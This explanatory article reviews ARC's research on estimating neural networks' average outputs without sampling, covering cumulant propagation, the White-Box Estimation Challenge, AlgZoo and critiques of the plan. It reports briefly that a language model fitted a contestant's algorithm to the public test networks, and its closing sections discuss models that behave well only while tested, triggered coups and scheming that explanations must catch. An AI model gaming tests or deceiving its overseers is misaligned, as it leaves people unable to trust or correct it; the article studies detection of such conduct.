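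The algorithm processes the vectors one at a time. It begins with the constant function 1 and multiplies it by a function that is 1 inside the first half-space and 0 outside. It replaces the product with the closest polynomial of low degree, then repeats the multiplication and approximation for each remaining half-space. The estimate is the exact average of the last polynomial.

If two vectors are at an angle of 60 degrees, their half-spaces overlap in a wedge of 120 degrees, so the exact probability that the point lies in both is 1/3. Assuming independence gives an estimate of 1/4. Approximating each half-space's indicator function with a polynomial of degree one gives 0.3296. For the first half-space, this polynomial is roughly 0.5 + 0.4z, where z is the point's coordinate in the direction of the first vector. Polynomials of degree three give 0.3329.

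To compete with sampling, the degree d should be the largest whole number with n^d at most 1/ε². With 100 dimensions and a budget of a million samples, d is 3. The obvious way to find the closest polynomial takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is a million times too slow in this example. ARC reduced this to roughly 1/ε² by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated when the inputs follow a bell curve.

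ARC has a proof that the error shrinks at least as fast as it does with sampling, and Hilton showed an experiment in which it shrank slightly faster. He warned that the plot didn't show which method needs less compute to reach a given accuracy, because it counted one polynomial term as equal to one sample, although a term takes more compute.

The result also requires the vectors to be equally random in every direction. ARC could extend it to some distributions without this symmetry, but not all, and had no solution for half-spaces that a learning algorithm chose.

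### Products of random functions

In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extended the method to networks of the form

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · ... · F(c_k, x),

where F is a simple function and c₁ to c_k are random. For half-spaces, F is 1 or 0 depending on which side of the boundary x lies.

Random logical formulas also fit this form. In the #3-SAT problem, each factor is a clause such as "x₁ or not x₅ or x₈", and the average of the product is the fraction of true/false assignments that satisfy every clause. A random clause holds for 7/8 of assignments. With 20 variables and 50 clauses, the presumption of independence predicts that about 1,300 of the million or so assignments satisfy every clause. A better estimate has to allow for variables that occur in several clauses.

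The general method alternates between multiplying in the next factor exactly and simplifying the result, which would otherwise grow exponentially. The difficulty is deciding what to discard. G has the product so far, g, but multiplying out the remaining factors, f, would take too long. Instead, G can use the distribution those factors come from to work out which features of g are likely to affect the average of f times g, and keep only those. To do this, it averages the matrix f fᵀ over the possible values of f and keeps the part of g that lies along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue it leaves out limits the error. ARC has been able to do this calculation quickly enough only when F and the distributions are highly symmetric.

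Permanents of random tables are the least successful case. A permanent is a sum of many products, so dividing it by their number gives an average. If the entries are +1 or −1 at random, the products are uncorrelated, so there is no structure to find and matching sampling is trivial. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, and their average is typically about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ away from 0. An estimator that always returns 0 is much more accurate than a sampler that checks a million products, which is typically off by about 0.001.

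If the entries are 0 or 1, the products are correlated, and ARC's estimator does not yet match sampling. For the half-spaces and #3-SAT, ARC's methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. ARC released these results as internal notes because a full paper might take some time.

In all of these problems θ is empty, so they test whether G can match sampling without an explanation, but not whether good explanations exist or E can find them. ARC thinks any treatment of trained networks must build on the random cases. It has since applied the same approach to deep networks with random weights and made partial progress on networks with one trained layer, where π is no longer empty.

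## Estimating a random network's average output without running it

ARC's main concrete result concerns *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), the simplest kind of neural network, in which matrix multiplications alternate with a nonlinear function. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of a particular MLP with random parameters from its weights, without running it on any input. If the network is wide enough for its depth, the estimate is more accurate than random sampling with the same amount of computation.

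The network has L hidden layers and width n, meaning that the input, the output and every hidden layer each consist of n numbers. Every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common starting point for training. The input numbers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average of each output number over all such inputs.

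The estimator receives the weights of a particular network, and each network has its own correct answer. Much earlier theory instead describes how random networks behave on average over their weights. Wu and colleagues average over networks only to measure how large the estimator's errors are.

Running the network once takes about n² multiplications per layer. Sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε², so for a fixed depth it takes on the order of n²/ε² multiplications in total.

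### Passing cumulants through the layers

The new estimator is a version of *cumulant propagation*, which ARC described in 2022 for circuits that add and multiply.

The statistics that it passes from layer to layer are called *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. In general, the average of a product is a sum over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups, where each group contributes one cumulant, written κ. For two variables,

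E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y),

so κ(X, Y) is the covariance. If X, Y and Z all have mean 0, then E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z). A third-order cumulant therefore measures a relationship among three variables that their means and covariances don't account for. For variables that jointly follow a bell curve, every cumulant of order three or more is 0. Setting an unknown cumulant to 0 extends the presumption of independence from pairs of variables to larger groups.

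A layer of width 256 has 256 means, 65,536 covariances, about 17 million third-order cumulants and about 4 billion fourth-order ones, including many duplicates. The algorithm therefore tracks cumulants only up to some order K. It starts with the input, whose means are 0, variances are 1 and other cumulants are 0, and then alternates between two steps.

The matrix step is exact. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the new means are W times the old means. The new covariance matrix is WΣWᵀ, where Σ is the old covariance matrix and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. For a cumulant of order k, which has k indices, the algorithm applies W once to each index.

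**The nonlinear step** is approximate. The algorithm rewrites the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which ARC had also used for half-spaces. For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, the expansion of ReLU begins

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + ...

The coefficients depend on the mean and variance of the neuron's input, so the algorithm works them out separately for each neuron. A general formula then expresses each outgoing cumulant in terms of these coefficients and the incoming cumulants. Its terms correspond to the different ways of linking the neurons involved, and the algorithm keeps only some of them. For two neurons whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance ρ, the covariance after ReLU is

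0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + ...

if the inputs follow a bell curve. The second-order version of the algorithm keeps only the first term. After the last layer, the algorithm returns the means.

The low-order versions are older. Frey and Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance in 1999, and Fischer and colleagues used covariances to train small image classifiers in 2022. Wu and colleagues extended the method to any order and worked out how its error depends on the width of a random network.

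### A layer by hand

Take a tiny network with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and let the first matrix produce

Z₁ = X₁ and Z₂ = 0.6X₁ + 0.8X₂.

Z₁ and Z₂ both have mean 0. Z₂ has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the same as Z₁, and their covariance is 0.6.

Next we apply ReLU. Each neuron's mean becomes 0.399, and its average square becomes 0.5 because ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero. The variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. These values are exact because the inputs to the first ReLU follow a bell curve. The covariance is approximately 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, while the exact value is 0.180.

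Suppose a second-layer neuron subtracts one result from the other and applies ReLU again. The difference has mean 0 and estimated variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. If it followed a bell curve with this variance, its average after ReLU would be 0.399 × √0.382 = 0.246.

The true average is 0.178. Treating the two neurons as independent would have given 0.329, so tracking the covariance removes a bit more than half of the error. Using the exact covariance would have lowered the estimate only to 0.227. Most of the remaining error arises because the difference does not follow a bell curve. For example, both first-layer neurons output 0 on about 35% of inputs, which makes the difference exactly 0.

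In a wide network, a neuron adds up hundreds of terms like these instead of two. Sums of many weakly related terms tend towards a bell curve, so the approximation improves as the network gets wider.

### Two corrections

The basic recipe underestimates each neuron's variance, and extra width doesn't fix this. In a wide random network, the correlation ρ between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256. The second term in the covariance formula above is then only about 2% of the first, and this fraction shrinks as n grows. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, for which ρ is 1 at any width. Keeping only the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341.

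For example, a neuron might add up 256 unrelated ReLU outputs, half with weight +1/16 and half with weight −1/16. The true variance of its input is 0.341, so its average after ReLU should be about 0.233. Wrongly setting the variance to 0.25 gives an estimate of 0.199, which is 14% too low. The error would still be 14% with a million terms and weights scaled to match.

Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. They expand powers of the activation function, such as the square of ReLU, as well as the function itself, and compute what they call *power cumulants*. At second order, this gives the exact variance for a bell-curve input, as in the calculation by hand.

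The second correction applies when K is odd. If K is 1, the algorithm tracks means but not variances, although the average after ReLU depends on both. The corrected version also tracks the layer's average variance. This one number captures the main effect because a neuron's variance is a sum of squared weights times the variances in the previous layer. None of these terms is negative, so they can't cancel, and in a wide random network every neuron's squared weights add up to nearly the same total. If K is 3, the corrected version similarly adds one number, the *full trace*, which is the sum of all fourth-order cumulants whose indices come in matching pairs.

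With both corrections, the mean squared error in the experiments shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n^K in wide networks. Without them, the error stayed about the same at every width, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

### What the theorems guarantee

The corrected algorithm has a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. When ε² is at most of order 1/n², a *factorised* version reduces the time to order n/ε² by storing the highest-order cumulants in a more compact form. This makes it faster than sampling by a factor of n at the same accuracy.

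These theorems are easier to understand by looking at one value of K at a time. The table ignores constant factors.

| Highest order K | Cost, in runs of the network | Number of random samples with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n |
| 2 | n | n² |
| 3 | n² | n³ |
| 3, factorised | n | n³ |
| 4, factorised | n² | n⁴ |

At width n = 256, for example, second-order propagation takes about as much compute as 256 runs of the network but is about as accurate as 65,536 samples. Getting slightly more accuracy than that requires K = 3, which in the basic version takes as much compute as n² runs, the same as sampling. The first theorem covers all such cases, so it guarantees only that propagation matches sampling. The factorised version takes only as much compute as n runs for the same step, which explains the advantage in the second theorem.

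Both theorems assume a fixed number of layers and a polynomial activation function, so they don't strictly apply to ReLU, though Wu and colleagues think they could extend the proofs. The theorems concern the average error over random weights, so they don't guarantee accuracy for every network. They describe what happens as the width grows, but don't specify how wide a network has to be.

That width depends on the depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. If so, doubling the depth at K = 3 could make the error eight times as large. The sampling error, measured in the same way, doesn't depend on depth. Their experiments roughly agreed with this formula for deep networks.

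### Results at width 256

The experiments used ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. To find each network's correct average output, the researchers ran it on about 17 billion random inputs. They compared the algorithms with sampling, measuring the compute each used in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications.

For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the mean squared error of the factorised algorithms was about a thousandth of that of sampling with the same number of FLOPs. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling, and the algorithms kept an advantage over budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4.

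Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard technique that spreads sample points more evenly than chance would, improved sampling by at most a factor of about ten. Results were similar with two other activation functions in place of ReLU. The algorithms did badly in narrow networks, where raising K could make them worse. Constant factors also affect the amount of computation. The table suggests that the factorised third-order method should take about as much computation as 256 runs at this width, but in one test with four hidden layers it took about as much as 5,700.

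The large improvements in FLOP counts reflect what an efficient implementation might achieve, and the current program is somewhat less efficient than they suggest. Because κ(X, Y) equals κ(Y, X), a table of cumulants contains many duplicates. The program still calculates these, but the researchers subtract that work from their counts. They also report that most of the running time goes on operations that make up only a small fraction of the FLOPs. They expect better programming to solve this problem and publish the actual running times separately.

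The paper's result is some of the best evidence for the matching sampling principle, since nobody doubts that the method is mechanistic. The paper also reports a large advantage for rare events, which matter more for safety than ordinary averages do. But the method requires a formula for the input distribution, and nobody has one for photographs or human conversations.

### Training without samples

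The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use it in place of a loss measured on examples. Wu and colleagues tried this by training a small network to imitate a random one, which is called distillation. The random network had width 16, the smaller one had width 8, and both had four hidden layers.

Training without samples worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar number of FLOPs per step. This is probably in part because the network stops being random once training begins, and the method is only known to be accurate for random networks. The test also used very narrow networks, where cumulant propagation works least well.

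### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is confident that someone can improve these algorithms considerably. In May 2026 it launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that current methods break down as depth grows, and that ARC hopes to solve the problem for random networks first, then adapt the solution to each step of training. "White-box" means an algorithm can use the network's weights as well as its outputs.

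Contestants submit a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer. A library counts the program's FLOPs, so faster hardware doesn't help. According to AIcrowd, the score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the FLOP budget used, although the discount for using less is limited. The organisers determine the prizes by running the final entries on unseen networks. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, and may have language models write the code. ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would be mechanistic.

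| Round (2026) | Width | Layers | FLOPs allowed per network | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from May | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1, June and July | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

In every round, the budget is enough to run the network about 65,000 times, counting one multiplication and one addition per weight.

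The leading entries in the warm-up appeared to be variants of ARC's factorised third-order method, with learned networks that used the cumulants to refine the estimate. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) then announced that the next networks would be four times as deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods at that depth tended to be variations on sampling.

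The conjectured error formula suggests why. For 32 layers of width 256, (L/n)³ is 1/512, while sampling with the whole budget has a relative error of about 1/65,000. Third-order propagation would probably not close that gap even if the unknown constant were well below 1.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is the most detailed account of the entries. It is an unofficial survey of the published write-ups, made by a contestant with the help of a language model, and it misses most of the strongest entries. One contestant who looked through 1,405 scored submissions found that 864 scored better than their own entry, and that almost none of these came with an explanation.

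According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, cumulant propagation fails in deep networks because errors in neurons' means pass to the next layer at almost full strength and build up over 32 layers. One team found that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46 times at 4 layers to 1.3 times at 32. The fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB.

### What the leading published entries did

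The leading published methods in Phase 1 ran the network, but on carefully chosen inputs. Doubling the input to a ReLU network of this kind doubles its output, so it is enough to average the output over the directions of the input and calculate the effect of its length exactly. Several teams independently arrived at the same 66,048 directions, which are the two directions along each line in 129 sets of 256 perpendicular lines. One team proved that, for very wide networks, no other fixed set of the same size could be noticeably better unless some of its points had negative weights.

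The teams saved further computation by skipping neurons that almost never fire and treating neurons that almost always fire as linear. The lowest error that jamesrahenry lists for a published method is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling. These entries use the mathematical structure of random ReLU networks, but they still estimate an average by running examples, so they aren't "mechanistic" by ARC's definition.

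The best published method that used no samples, from Team Puffi, had about eight times the error of the chosen directions on the same networks. But it improved on ARC's algorithms by compressing the fourth-order cumulants into at most four patterns per layer instead of storing them in full. Its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method, and 48% lower than that of the fourth-order method with about 1/200th of the computation. So ARC's algorithms were evidently not the best possible mechanistic ones, though no published alternative matched sampling.

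Analytic estimates were also useful for correcting samples. Another Team Puffi entry calculated the average activations at the ninth layer and compared them with the averages from its chosen inputs. It then estimated how much of the difference would carry through to the last layer and subtracted most of that amount. The correction reduced the final error by about 18%.

The top-scoring entry in Phase 1 had an error of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 18 times lower than plain sampling's. Its author had not explained how it worked, so it may or may not be mechanistic. Before Phase 1 closed, two other entries had errors far lower than any published method could explain, but they disappeared when the organisers recalculated the public scores. AIcrowd was still testing the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks when it opened Phase 2, and no official results had appeared by early October 2026.

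The scoring system had weaknesses too. One contestant found that a language model had fitted its algorithm to the public test networks. Another disclosed that one of their entries had benefited from a fault in the FLOP counter, which counted only about half the work in certain operations. In Phase 2, contestants must do all their calculations through the counter.

### The current round

AIcrowd says it made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. For 16 layers of width 1,024, (L/n)³ is about 1/262,000, a quarter of the relative error of sampling with the full budget. This comparison again leaves out the unknown constant, so cumulant propagation seems competitive with sampling but not certain to beat it.

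A separate experiment by jamesrahenry also supports this. It compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling on a small budget, equivalent to about 512 samples at width 256. The two did about equally well on the Phase 1 networks. At width 1,024, the analytic method kept its advantage until the networks had about 48 layers or more. However, the full contest budget allows over a hundred times as many samples at width 256, which would improve sampling but not a fixed analytic formula.

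*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an early Phase 2 entry, describes a weighted average of 75% covariance propagation and 25% sampling. The average reduced the baseline error by about 25% while using less than a tenth of the budget. The two methods have different errors, so averaging cancels part of them. This supports using mechanistic estimates in practice, but not the stronger claim that they make sampling unnecessary.

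The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is also offering prizes for ideas, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour new mechanistic ideas over methods that rely on sampling or finely tuned constants, so an entry can win one of these prizes without having the best score. This makes sense for ARC because a better way of tracking cumulants might still be useful in trained networks, whereas the contestants' specially chosen directions exploit a simple input distribution and random weights.

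## Explaining trained networks

A network with random weights hasn't learned any concepts, so we can't use an estimate of its average output to find out whether some part of it refers to a diamond. That requires an estimator that works on trained networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction. The result for random MLPs is part of the base case, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

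### Why the random-weight methods fail

Cumulant propagation treats the activations in each layer as roughly following a bell curve, then corrects for the largest departures from it. In a wide random network, the low-order cumulants capture those departures. The many higher-order effects mostly cancel because a neuron with random weights adds them up with random signs. Training can line up the signs so that these effects add up instead of canceling.

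For example, suppose a layer has 256 uncorrelated activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and every third-order cumulant is 0.001. If a neuron in the next layer adds up these activations with weights of +1/16 or −1/16 chosen at random, the third-order cumulant of its input is typically 0.001 or less. If all the weights are +1/16, the contributions add up and the cumulant is 0.001 × 256³/16³, or about 4.1. The neuron's input might then be 4.3 about 5% of the time and −0.23 otherwise. Its average output after ReLU would be 0.22, compared with 0.40 if the input were normally distributed with the same mean and variance.

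An estimator that tracks third-order cumulants would catch this. But training could also line up tenth-order effects, and a layer of this width has about 10²⁴ tenth-order cumulants. ARC therefore wants to give the estimator advice about which higher-order cumulants matter in a particular network. Another algorithm would update this advice at every step of gradient descent.

### Structure plus noise

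Wu and colleagues propose treating a trained network's weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random part. They take the idea from Terence Tao's work on "structure versus randomness" in mathematics. The twin primes calculation similarly accounts exactly for divisibility by small primes and treats everything else as random.

A matrix connecting two layers of width 256 has 65,536 weights. If training had added one strong pattern to a random matrix, 512 numbers could describe that pattern, one for each neuron in the two layers. An estimator could follow the pattern's effects exactly and use cumulant propagation for the rest. The small networks that Gross and colleagues studied were somewhat like this, with one dominant pattern.

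A large network presumably has many patterns of varying strength, and there may be no clear boundary between the weakest patterns and the noise. Wu and colleagues leave the details to future work. They expect that finding the structure will require a record of training or, if an adversary chose the weights, a record of how the adversary chose them.

### Training one layer

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights leading into that layer are random and stay fixed. Gradient descent trains only the weights that combine the hidden neurons into a single number, z, which then passes through a final activation function. ARC wants to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does, for every possible choice of the trained weights, on average over the random ones.

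Cumulant propagation isn't suitable for trained networks, because the trained weights could make high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead tries to calculate the cumulants of z directly from the input, which would be enough to find the average output. It approximates z by a polynomial in the inputs and puts the coefficients of each degree in a table. With 100 inputs, the degree-two table has 100 × 100 entries and the degree-three table has a million.

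The estimator receives these tables as its advice. They are short enough to satisfy the matching sampling principle as long as the competing sampler runs fewer samples than there are hidden neurons. ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside gradient descent.

The unsolved step is computing the cumulants of z from the tables. This is easy if the polynomial has only a degree-two table, A. The variance of z is then 2 × trace(A²) and its third-order cumulant is 8 × trace(A³), where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), these formulas give 2.5 and 9. In general, each cumulant is an infinite sum over the ways of linking copies of all the tables.

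If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs a fast way to calculate each linked product, which is called tensor network contraction, and a way to tell in advance which products are negligible. When discussing its 2026 result on random MLPs, ARC said it was also studying these contractions in their own right, partly because harder MLP cases seem to need them. ARC has not announced a solution for the trained layer in its later posts.

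Even a complete solution would cover a narrow case, with one hidden layer, one trained layer and normally distributed inputs. ARC was unsure whether the method would beat sampling in practice. The algorithm would probably be complicated, which could make it slow. However, its guarantee would cover even the worst possible weights, and ordinary training might produce easier ones.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

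ARC has also studied networks whose weights are all set by training, but which are small enough to analyse by hand. Its *AlgZoo*, published in early 2026, is a collection of such networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that perform four kinds of simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. In the list 2, 7, 5, that is the third position.

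These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time. At each step, they use the same matrices to update a small set of activations called the hidden state. ARC describes three of them in detail.

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | How well ARC can explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Fully, with far less computation than sampling |
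| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully, roughly matching sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly, with no adequate estimate of its accuracy |

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network calculates a score for each position and picks the position with the higher score. The difference between the scores is a linear function of the two numbers within each of six regions of the plane. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients on the two numbers differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal. The predicted error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

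By surprise accounting, the explanation comes to about 40 bits. Fourteen are for the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, four are for comparing coefficients in the easy regions, and 22 are for the near-equality in the other two regions. ARC counts an explanation as complete if its total is no higher than the bits of selection that training applied to the network. ARC thinks 40 bits of selection is plausible here, since training probably had to push the coefficients close together. From the analysis, ARC also learned how to build by hand a version of the network that is always right, with every weight equal to +1 or −1.

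The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so for the 32-parameter network ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking them one by one. ARC again built a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions and found five. Two together track the largest number so far. One approximately holds the largest of the earlier numbers, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Given the list 2, 7, 5, they hold 2 and 5 after the second number, then 7 and 0 after the third. Other neurons track the largest number when one item is left out. Leaving out the 7 lowers the maximum to 5, which shows that 7 is the largest number and 5 the second largest.

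Using this idea, ARC built a network with 22 hidden neurons that is 99% accurate. ARC also analyzed five of the trained network's 16 neurons, but it could not match most of the 16 to neurons in the handmade network. The other eleven are mostly more densely connected, and the analysis of the first five ignored small errors that matter more for more complicated neurons. So ARC partly understands how the trained network works but cannot use this to estimate well how often it is right.

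One reader of the post found that the network becomes 100% accurate if every number except the largest two is replaced by zero, and that disabling almost any neuron badly damages it. An ARC researcher asked whether this analysis could be used to estimate the network's accuracy, which would require deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

Sampling is hard to match even here. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications. A laptop can do 10,000 runs in a fraction of a second, which is enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger models in the collection. In a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described the target as "surprisingly difficult". Language models can easily do the same tasks,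 so a method that fails on these networks has little chance of fully explaining a language model.

### Compression as explanation

Analysing each neuron by hand won't work for a network with billions of parameters. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center explained in 2026 that the center needs a general format for describing structure, and that its best guess is some form of compression.

A string of bits with a simple but unlikely property always has a shorter description than a typical string. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. For example, a record of a million fair coin flips normally takes a million bits, but if 51% of the flips happen to be heads, a suitable code can save roughly 280 bits. A trained network's low loss is a very unlikely property, so its weights must have a shorter description than typical weights.

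However, that description may be useless. "The thousandth network on the list of all networks with a loss below 0.1" identifies a network exactly, but finding it would require testing an enormous number of others. ARC therefore considers versions of these measures that limit how long the program may run.

Kolmogorov complexity also fails to separate structure from noise. A million fair coin flips have a complexity of about a million bits, although "a million random bits" describes everything notable about them. *Sophistication* measures only the structure. A string's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. For a network, the advice could describe a structured distribution from which the actual weights look like a random draw. An estimator that works for typical draws should then work for this network. This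 would turn a question about one unusual network into a question about random ones, which is the kind ARC has had success with.

The shortest description of AlphaZero is useless as advice, because using it means repeating the training. A full list of the weights takes no time to unpack but doesn't explain anything. Winer suggests a sequence of ever longer and faster programs that would lie between these extremes, but what those programs would contain is an open question.

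The Alignment Research Center doesn't think compressing the weights is quite the right goal. Suppose a network first passes its weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and uses the result as its real program. That program could be highly structured even if the weights look random. The advice would then have to compress the output of the function.

Winer calls many of these ideas half-baked and admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example. The 32-parameter network probably isn't an exception, because researchers worked out its symmetries by hand and have no general way to encode what they found as advice.

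### Facts without deeper reasons

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks the plan is most likely to fail on what ARC calls *empirical regularities*. The standard example is "Obama" following "Barack". American political history explains why the two words appear together in the training data, but it is not a mechanism inside the network, so an explanation of the network has to include the pairing as an unexplained fact.

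It is hard to decide which facts to accept. For example, one could accept that a model behaves well in tests whenever people ask it to, and attribute this to a pattern from its training data. This would defeat the purpose of the explanation, because the model might behave well only while it is being tested.

ARC planned to use a scoring rule that rewards explanations for covering what matters most, rather than draw a strict line between the two kinds of fact. A search algorithm would improve the score until it had used a set percentage of the compute used for training. Matolcsi objects that the scoring rule may reward the wrong work. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that included gravity would normally be better. But a search rewarded for finding such connections could use all its compute on physics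 that the model never learned, and never reach the facts relevant to deception.

The score would therefore have to reward only connections the model itself uses. Matolcsi doubts that this idea makes sense, partly because it seems to treat the model too much like a person. He also can't see how to apply it to a network that finds the second-largest number.

Excluding facts about the world doesn't solve the problem either, because some of them matter. For example, to estimate how likely a model is to encounter a signal that triggers a coup, we need to know what the model has learned about the situations it will face. Some facts about the model's own workings may also have deeper explanations that the model never learned, just as people don't know the causes of much of their own psychology.

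ARC also considered working backwards from catastrophes. A weaker but trusted AI, given plenty of time, would judge whether each of the model's actions was catastrophic. The search would then only have to explain why the answer was almost always no, which should direct it towards the relevant parts of the model. When Matolcsi left, however, ARC had no method for tracing relevance back through the weaker AI to the model.

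A model that uses a search engine raises a further problem, because its success depends partly on what is on the internet. ARC concluded that the explanation should cover as much about the internet as the model has learned. But then it's unclear what is being explained, because the model's actual success rate depends on the real internet, and the explanation covers only what the model has learned about it.

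The tasks in *AlgZoo* avoid all of this, because a formula defines both the inputs and the correct answers. ARC chose them largely for this reason. So explaining the 432-parameter network would be real progress, but it would not answer Matolcsi's objection.

### Sampling the world but not the model

One defence of ARC's plan is that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. It trains networks to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack" but to learn a general rule for falling objects, although nobody specifies which facts to treat in which way. A good scoring rule for explanations might draw the same distinction. Deception would then need an explanation, because the model works out when to deceive rather than memorising when to do so.

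Matolcsi was not persuaded. Gradient descent learns a rule because the rule lowers the loss, but the explanation has to cover scheming even if scheming doesn't improve the model's performance, while leaving out other things that don't improve it. He could not see what would make the search for an explanation include scheming and leave out the rest.

Another possibility is to make the question purely mathematical. One network can generate realistic inputs from random numbers, and a second can define what counts as a catastrophe, so how often the model causes one is precisely defined. But the generative network was trained on real data, so it needs an explanation too. An ARC researcher conceded that no realistic use of heuristic explanations in alignment could avoid empirical regularities, but still thought these regularities would be easier to deal with once there was a working notion of explanation.

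Winer samples the data but not the model, arguing that nothing has optimised the world to fool us unless somebody has poisoned the data. This suggests an answer to Matolcsi's question of where to draw the line. We can measure that "Obama" follows "Barack" because it is a fact about text, and the explanation only has to show how the weights reproduce it. But good behaviour on samples is not enough to establish that the model behaves well, because that is a fact about the model.

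In simple cases, this approach uses data more efficiently than ordinary sampling. Suppose a model outputs 1 when its input is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and the inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 0. If we run the model on T examples and average the outputs, the expected squared error is 0.25/T. If we instead use the examples to estimate the mean and calculate the average output from the resulting bell curve, the error is about 0.16/T. If the threshold is 3, so that the model rarely outputs 1, the second method's error is about 69 times smaller than the first's.

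These gains depend on the inputs following a bell curve. If they don't, the calculated answer will generally stay wrong however many examples we collect. Winer accepts that the method needs some prior assumption about the distribution, which he suggests could be as flexible as a deep generative model with unknown parameters. For conversations with a chatbot, the fitted distribution would have to capture a huge number of facts like the one about Obama, and it might end up nearly as complicated as the language model. An optimisation process would also have produced it, so the argument that nothing has optimised the world to fool us might not apply.

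ARC has spent very little time on this problem. Winer says ARC recently went from not knowing how to approach it to having a series of well-defined technical questions. Wu and colleagues also list handling inputs known only through examples as a major open challenge.

### How likely is success?

Christiano divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second, which he gives less than a 50% chance, is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His evidence is that mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. He hopes gradient descent can likewise explain what it finds.

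The Hadamard conjecture in mathematics is also a possible counterexample. According to the conjecture, for every size divisible by 4 there is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but Matolcsi reports that he and his colleagues could not find a simple heuristic argument for it. ARC therefore seems committed to saying that the conjecture is false or that its explanation has not been found.

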